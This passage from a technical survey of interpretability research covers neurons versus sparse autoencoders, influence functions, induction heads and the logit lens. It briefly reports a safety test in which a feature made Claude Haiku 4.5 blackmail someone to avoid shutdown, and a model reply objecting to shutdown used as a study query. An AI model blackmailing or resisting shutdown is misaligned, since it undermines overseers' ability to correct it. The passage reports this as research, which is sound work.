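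As with neurons, users can't rely on a latent's label to tell them what the latent does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Both came from a cross-layer transcoder, an SAE relative that researchers use to build attribution graphs. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to be about color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

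The same problem arose in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which it normally refused to do. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation, but only one made the model blackmail someone when they strengthened it. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for talking about it.

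Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections could help a language model predict which of several similar features would steer the output. A score of 0 meant the model always ranked the right feature first, 1 meant it always ranked it last, and random rankings would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355, still far from reliable.

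## Was the case against single neurons itself a mistake?

After the mixed results with sparse autoencoders, it was unclear how much easier they were to use than plain neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared the two for tracing how a language model produces an output and found that neurons worked about as well. By November, several researchers were arguing that people can interpret most neurons in modern models directly. If they are right, the field gave up on neurons because of evidence from early models that doesn't apply to later ones.

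### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that does a particular job. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuits that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top few, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. They did the same with SAE latents. Each circuit received a score:

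faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. It is m_full in the intact model, m_circuit when only the circuit is working, and m_none when every unit is at its average. If these are 5, 4.6 and 1, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. In a second test, the researchers set only the circuit's units to their averages, which should destroy the preference.

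Neurons had needed much larger circuits than SAEs in earlier comparisons. Two changes closed the gap.

One change was to use the neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's outputs as the "neurons", but each output is a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. As with BERT's 768 numbers, nothing encourages features to line up with these outputs. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

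The other change was a better estimate of each neuron's influence. Most researchers had used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which compares a sentence x with an altered version x′ and scores each neuron v by

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

They calculate the gradient in a simplified copy of the network. Where the real network computes z × σ(z), with σ(z) between 0 and 1, the copy fixes σ(z) at its value for the input sentence, so z is multiplied by a constant. One gradient calculation then replaces the ten that integrated gradients used. The final tests still ran on the original network.

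With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE latents. The scores also don't account for the uninterpretable error that an SAE leaves when it reconstructs the activations. Neurons avoid this error because they are parts of the model itself.

Arora and colleagues then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. The groups matched those that earlier researchers had found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not affect the top answer. Across 50 such questions, changing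 the strength of a single neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These results don't show that each neuron has one meaning, because the neurons in a small circuit can have unrelated functions in other sentences. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### InceptionV1, retrained

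In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped write *Zoom In* and the study in which GPT-4 explained neurons, both of which contributed to the case against single neurons. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

*Zoom In* presented a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Its researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

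InceptionV1's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look harder to interpret than they were. Designers have since changed image networks to help deep layers learn. When he applied such changes to InceptionV1, without altering its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

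He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and they were readable at every size. The smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks mixed unrelated things when they ran out of neurons, the small ones should have been the hardest to read.

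This is close to the experiment missing from Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of image networks, which differed in design as well as size. But whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is partly a matter of judgment, so the result would be firmer if online workers had to predict which images activate each neuron, as they did in that comparison.

The original InceptionV1 also provides evidence that neurons can miss features even in its early layers, which were never considered messy. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to those layers and found curve detectors that nobody had seen by examining single neurons, filling gaps in the known set. Overflow in the late layers can't explain why these early-layer detectors were missed.

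### How one neuron comes to detect "diy" and "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron learns to detect one thing, then something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

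Under recursive generalization, a researcher who knows one of a neuron's meanings knows where to look for the others. That knowledge is almost no help under superposition, because many other combinations of meanings would have worked almost as well.

People are good at finding connections after the fact. Almost any two topics have some link, so a plausible story about a neuron in a trained model is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training gives better evidence, because the intermediate step has to appear before the final one.

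### Two poles and one main job

Many recent language models use gated neurons, which differ from the simple kind. In Llama and Qwen, a gated neuron has two lists of weights, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) is a smooth function similar to max(0, z). It acts as a gate because it is large when g · x is well above zero and close to zero when g · x is well below zero. If g · x = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u · x = 2 and about −5.7 when u · x = −2. If g · x = −3, the activation's magnitude is only about 0.3 for both values of u · x.

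The neuron then multiplies its activation a by its output weights w and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Because w is fixed, positive and negative activations move the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In the 2023 study with GPT-4, only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

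### Most of the effect comes from strong activations

In November, a second Goodfire team tested how much a model depends on its weak activations, which are usually the hardest to describe (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token and layer, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

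Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Judging a neuron by its circuits is different from judging it by whether the texts that activate it look alike, because texts on different subjects can involve the same computation. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

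AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
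- **Writing:** A language model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative, and it resembles the test of a neuron's effects that Bills and colleagues had used only sparingly. The 95% on the detection test is weaker evidence than it appears, because a description can pass even if it is too broad. For a neuron that fires only on the word "cat", the description "animals" could pass, because most random passages contain no animals. Including passages about dogs would make the test harder.

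### What a neuron contributes

Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by what made it fire. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classified neurons by how their input and output weights interact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, took this further by asking what each neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires.

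To turn the output weights w, a long list of numbers, into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced it in July to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens estimates how a small change in the middle of the network affects later layers, averaged over many positions in many texts. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average.

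One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output shows what those inputs share. It fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the output toward "John". The tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

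Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts cases, so we can't compare it directly with Cammarata's 90%, which counts poles. The "John" example also shows that the new standard is easier to meet, because the neuron counts as having one meaning even though the two Johns are different people, or a person and a piece of software, that share a name.

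Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to neurons. Some researchers had thought the same direction might mean different things in different layers. When Shone and Dunlap moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

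*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about assigning a single meaning to a vector. Hewitt trained one vector that made a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each made the model perform one task, but when added together made it perform an unrelated third. He trained these vectors to behave this way, so neurons' output weights may not do the same. Still, a description of a neuron's output needs testing at all the strengths at which the neuron normally fires.

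### How loose is the definition of "one job"?

Cammarata says his percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. If he considers only strong activations, about 97% of the poles in some small samples are free of arbitrary mixtures. Bricken and colleagues sampled each neuron's whole range of activations, so their median score of 0 and Cammarata's 90% come from different tests as well as different models.

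The Goodfire ablation is a good reason to give strong activations more weight. But the 2.9% rise in loss is an average over many tokens and could hide serious damage to a rare ability.

Counting poles separately also raises the total with one job. If one pole of a neuron responds to French cooking and the other to tax law, Cammarata's method counts two poles with one job each, while counting whole neurons gives one neuron with two unrelated jobs. His method makes sense for gated neurons, whose two signs have opposite effects, but it doesn't show that 90% of neurons have one job.

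Other researchers still find several concepts in a single neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be too vague, and gives each such neuron several descriptions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split neurons in Llama and Gemma models into "vocabulary channels", directions that each relate strongly to a few words. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, even the neurons most important for one concept consistently responded to others, but different concepts tended to activate them at different strengths. These findings are more consistent with a neuron having a few describable roles than with it having only one.

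### Larger models use more neurons per token

A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the Goodfire sparsity result held across models. They took 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. They then measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share of neurons fell as the models grew. The number rose:

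| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

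Which measure matters depends on the researcher's goal. A falling share suggests that each neuron is active in fewer situations, which should make it easier to label. But explaining everything behind one prediction requires reading more neurons in a larger model. Most questions are narrower. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits explain one choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 preserve the model's predictions of every possible next token.

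Inactive neurons may account for part of the falling share. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large and varied set of texts.

The Goodfire figure also left out the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept all of that expert's activations. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

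### Does the router do the sorting?

Expert neurons may look specialized because the router has already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives only computer code, a neuron inside it can't fire on poetry, even if poetry would activate it.

inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models. The expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. In those models, then, much of the apparent clarity came from sorting. They haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

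This may not matter to someone using the whole model, since a neuron never receives tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But it does matter for a claim about neurons in general, because dense models have no router. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, doesn't have this problem.

### Can readable neurons explain complex behavior?

Knowing what each neuron does may not explain how thousands of them produce a lie or a plan. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and that this matters because people want interpretability most for behavior they don't expect. The pseudonymous author suggests testing neuron descriptions on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on strange tokens that trigger odd behavior, and on malicious prompts. An explanation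 should also predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, without training on labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behavior in models that had received extra training. Detection was a weak point for SAEs too, so neurons have not solved that problem, but they don't require training a dictionary first.

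Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from the goal that neurons and SAEs were both meant to serve, which was to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. The team now gives more attention to immediate safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and to describing a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This shift suggests that a complete list of readable parts may be less useful than researchers once hoped, but it isn't evidence that neurons are hard to read.

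### Superposition without unreadable neurons

A transformer could use superposition even if its individual neurons were readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity probably compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because it has to carry information from every layer in relatively few dimensions. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and Linsefors thinks the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

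This would reconcile the neuron results with the scaling study by Liu, Liu and Gore, because their formula uses the width of the residual stream. It would also mean that the toy model was roughly right about one part of a transformer and that researchers wrongly applied it to another.

Ruling out superposition would not prove that neurons are the right units either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that features can be at right angles to one another, with no superposition, and still not line up with single neurons.

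### What would settle it?

The early studies may have been right about the networks they examined, in which case their negative result failed to transfer to later models, just as positive results on MNIST failed to transfer to photographs. Or they may have been wrong even about those networks, because their methods were too weak to find what single neurons meant. The new studies changed the models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron, so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing their scores with the old ones.

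Cammarata has done part of the necessary experiment for image networks. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and found that the deep layers were still messy, though the responses of their worst neurons had spread to related concepts. So the architecture mattered, and the old tools weren't the only problem.

For language models, researchers could apply the Goodfire agents to GPT-2 XL and to the one-layer transformer from 2023. If most of those neurons were readable, that would mean the early tools were at fault. If they remained unreadable while Qwen's neurons passed the same tests, that would mean the models had changed. Researchers could then train matched models with simple neurons, gated neurons and experts to find out which design change was responsible.

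A fair test of the 90% figure would have raters score neurons, SAE latents and random directions from the same modern model without knowing which is which. The raters should see examples from the full range of activations and, separately, from the range that has most of the effect on the output. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study of Cammarata's claim.

Researchers also need a control for what counts as "related". They could show raters a mix of text pairs, some activating the same neuron and some activating different neurons, and ask whether the texts in each pair have something in common. If raters found a connection about equally often in both kinds of pair, recursive generalization would be little more than an after-the-fact explanation. A stricter test would use snapshots from training and ask people to predict what a neuron will respond to next.

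## Which other small-model findings changed on larger or different models?

Influence functions, induction heads and the logit lens all gave convincing results on small models, but later work changed what researchers conclude from them. Model size explains part of the change for influence functions and induction heads, and probably none of it for the logit lens.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

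Saliency maps attribute a network's output to parts of the input, while influence functions attribute it to training examples. They estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example were missing. Researchers could measure this directly, but they would have to retrain the network once for every example they removed.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics that avoids the retraining:

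change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z with respect to the parameters. The Hessian, H, is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing z lets the parameters move in a direction that raises the loss on z. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far they move, which is farther where the training loss is flat and less far where the other examples make it curve sharply. Taking the product with ∇L(z_test) converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

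Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which is its guess for each of 100 numbers. The loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², so H is 1 and the best θ is the mean of the numbers, which is 3. If one of the numbers is 102, its gradient is 3 − 102 = −99, and the formula predicts that removing it lowers θ by 99/100 = 0.99, to 2.01. The best θ for the other 99 numbers is their mean, which is 2.

The formula suits convex models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because their training loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. H therefore has an inverse, and retraining from any starting point reaches the same minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima. It is flat in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse, and curves downwards in others. Researchers also usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum. The standard remedy for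 the curvature problem is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. For a misclassified test digit, they removed each of the 500 most influential training digits in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a convolutional network that violated the formula's assumptions, because its loss was not convex and it had not finished training. The correlation was still 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST.

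The method could also find the cause of an error. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. A logistic regression model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many other children. For one such child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

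### What happened in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger networks. For each of two test images, they took the 40 training images with the most estimated influence and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The table gives the correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

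| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The estimates for ResNet-50 were already poor on MNIST, so the dataset wasn't the main problem. For the highest-loss image, the estimates for the three deepest networks were better on CIFAR-10's photographs than on MNIST's digits. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because the networks have less spare capacity on a harder task.

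Even on the small network, the accuracy of the influence estimates depended on the setup. Without weight decay, the correlation for the highest-loss image fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The estimates were also much worse for training images with little estimated influence than for the top-ranked images, which were the only ones Koh and Liang had checked.

On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

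### A different question from the intended one

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different valley from retraining that starts at the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones.
- Retraining continues to improve an unfinished network, whatever example is missing.
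- The formula treats the effect of removing an example as a straight line.
- Researchers can only approximate the product with H⁻¹.

The first three caused most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested. They are differences between the question researchers meant to ask and the one the formula answers, while the last two are errors in answering it. Bae and colleagues called the answer to the second question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

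(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ is the trained parameters and f is the network's output. The first term penalizes changes to the network's predictions on the training data, using a measure of difference D based on the loss. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near their trained values. In effect, the network forgets one example while changing as little else as possible.

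For a ResNet-20 trained on a tenth of MNIST, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the PBRF, but only 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.02 with retraining from the trained parameters. For a small fully connected network, the correlations were 0.98 with the PBRF and −0.55 with retraining from scratch.

These results are hard to compare with those of Basu and colleagues because Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, chosen at random, and most of them probably had little effect. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of error, so depth may matter less than the earlier results suggested.

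Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are accurate, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. That defense is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently without a certain document in its training data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original form's unrealistic assumptions.

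### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 3 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced H with a much more compact approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. They used it to study four language models, the smallest with 810 million parameters.

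The training passages that the estimates ranked highest changed with model size. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Someone who had studied only the smallest model might have concluded that language models generalize mainly by matching words.

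Despite this abstraction, influence still depended on word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a training passage noticeably influenced the answer "George Washington" only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. In the reverse order, the influence fell almost to zero.

Grosse and colleagues checked the accuracy of their influence estimates for language models only on the smallest model, and only against the PBRF, because retraining would have taken too much compute. The themes they found in the training passages rated most influential for the largest model are plausible, but nobody has confirmed that removing those passages would change its replies. They also searched only part of the training data and left out the attention layers' parameters.

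### Tests in which researchers knew the cause

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a test in which the cause of the model's harmful behavior was known. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to about 91%, while fine-tuning it on harmless examples alone had almost no effect. The harmful examples in a mixed dataset should therefore be the influential ones.

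When half the training examples were harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful one first at least 92% of the time. When only about 8% were harmful, they did so at most 7.3% of the time, no better than a random choice. A much simpler method, looking for training examples with similar internal activations, was right 97.7% of the time. The influence methods were also poor at matching sentences by emotion or type of grammatical change, though they almost always matched arithmetic problems by type.

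The matching tasks favor the simpler method, because Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same type were the most influential. Similarity is good at finding those examples, whether or not they caused the output. The harmful-data test is stronger evidence against influence functions, because the separate fine-tuning runs had established which group of examples caused the behavior.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to training from scratch. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same text without any sentence that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these questions, an influence function should rank the removed sentences highly.

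Success varied widely by property. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. The reflexive-pronoun result was much better in models trained on less text. A keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly because each test question contained the word to search for.

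Sentences without the property may still have been helpful. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to match "boy" with "his". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other top sentences for the grammar questions were relevant in this indirect way. For facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Influence functions will therefore often fail to return the source of a fact.

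### Following the whole training run

The most successful fix avoids the Hessian. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats training as one long calculation and computes how the final model's output depends on the weight given to each example at every update. The starting parameters and data order stay fixed, so only the training data can change the result. The method doesn't require the model to be convex or training to reach a minimum.

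The exact calculation was tested by removing random sets of 1% of the training examples, retraining, and comparing the predicted loss with the actual loss. The correlation was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The exact calculation worked on the same models, so the poor results of earlier methods came largely from their approximations.

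But that success didn't extend to a full training run of a much smaller language model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As MAGIC worked backwards through the 30,518 updates, the numbers in its calculation grew by about 0.4% per update. Over the whole run, this compounded to a factor of about 10⁵³, far more than standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite but not accurate, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

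The method worked well over stretches of 100 updates, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 on a model with 152 million parameters. The number of updates may therefore matter more than the number of parameters. However, Lee and colleagues changed the batch size along with the number of updates in some tests, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

A ranking of text blocks that is accurate for one training run may also be wrong for the next. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking of individual blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one. Patterns across categories of data did carry over. For instance, worked arithmetic examples were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

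*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) argues that retraining without one example is a noisy but valid test, and treats influence as a change in the whole range of models that training might produce. On that view, some of the low correlations in the earlier failures are due to chance in a single retraining run.

### Induction heads

Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss sudden changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also noted that researchers typically analyze such circuits in small, simplified models. The best-known circuit of this kind includes the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern.

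Suppose a text contains the invented name "Marvik", which the model reads as two tokens, "Mar" and "vik". When "Mar" appears again later, the circuit predicts "vik" in two steps:

1. At the first "vik", an attention head in an early layer looks back one token and records that the preceding token was "Mar".
2. At the second "Mar", the induction head in a later layer looks for a position with that record. It finds "vik" and raises the score of "vik" as the next token.

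The second step uses the result of the first, so the circuit needs at least two layers. It works for names the model has never seen because it copies from the text instead of relying on memorized pairs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was late in a text than near its beginning. The ability improved abruptly during training, at about the same time as induction heads formed. Removing the heads greatly reduced it in small models, but the researchers acknowledged that they had only correlational evidence for large ones.

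The term "in-context learning" also covers few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow". Literal copying can't produce that answer, because "slow" doesn't appear in the prompt. Other researchers had found function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. Adding those outputs to the model's activations can make it perform the task on a prompt without examples.

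In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads by disabling them in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads started out as induction heads during training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

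The evidence still supports the two-step copying mechanism and its contribution to in-context learning in small models, but not the broader idea that induction heads are the main mechanism behind few-shot learning in large models.

Model size explains only part of the difference. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss falls over a long text, where copying repeated names and phrases helps prediction, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks that often require more than copying. Testing a small model on few-shot tasks might have revealed some of the difference in 2022.

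### The logit lens

The logit lens is a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. A model normally turns the final contents of its residual stream, h_final, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(h_final)

Here norm rescales the numbers and U is the model's output matrix. The lens applies the same two operations to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This needs no training, and it could work because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If the layers gradually refine a prediction, the stream at earlier layers should already resemble its final state.

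The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 with results from GPT-2. The middle layers often produced plausible predictions of the next token, which later layers refined, so the lens was an attractive way to follow a prediction as it developed.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reported that the logit lens was unreliable on other model families, including BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT. In some models, its top prediction at many layers was the latest input token. Training doesn't require a transformer's middle layers to use the same coordinates as the last one, so a layer can contain a good prediction in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

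Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer ℓ:

scores = U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the constants b_ℓ to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, without changing the model. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did.

Model size probably didn't cause the original failure. The logit lens failed even on the smallest OPT model, which has about 125 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest GPT-2, so it didn't take a larger model to expose the problem. The cause is more likely some other difference between the model families, such as their design or training, but comparing finished models can't isolate which one.

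The logit lens is still useful for a quick first look because it takes very little compute, but nonsense output is weak evidence that a layer contains no prediction. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it could learn to use information in a layer that the model itself doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing the activations, and found that the directions with the most influence on the lens's output also tended to influence the model's output. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, is a newer way to read the middle layers.

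## Which small-model results held up, and can transfer be predicted?

Some findings about language models held across a wide range of sizes. The clearest concerns refusal, which is when a chat model declines harmful requests. In open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, researchers could switch much of this behavior on or off using a single direction in activation space.

### One direction for refusal

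Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 chat models from five families, after early work on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

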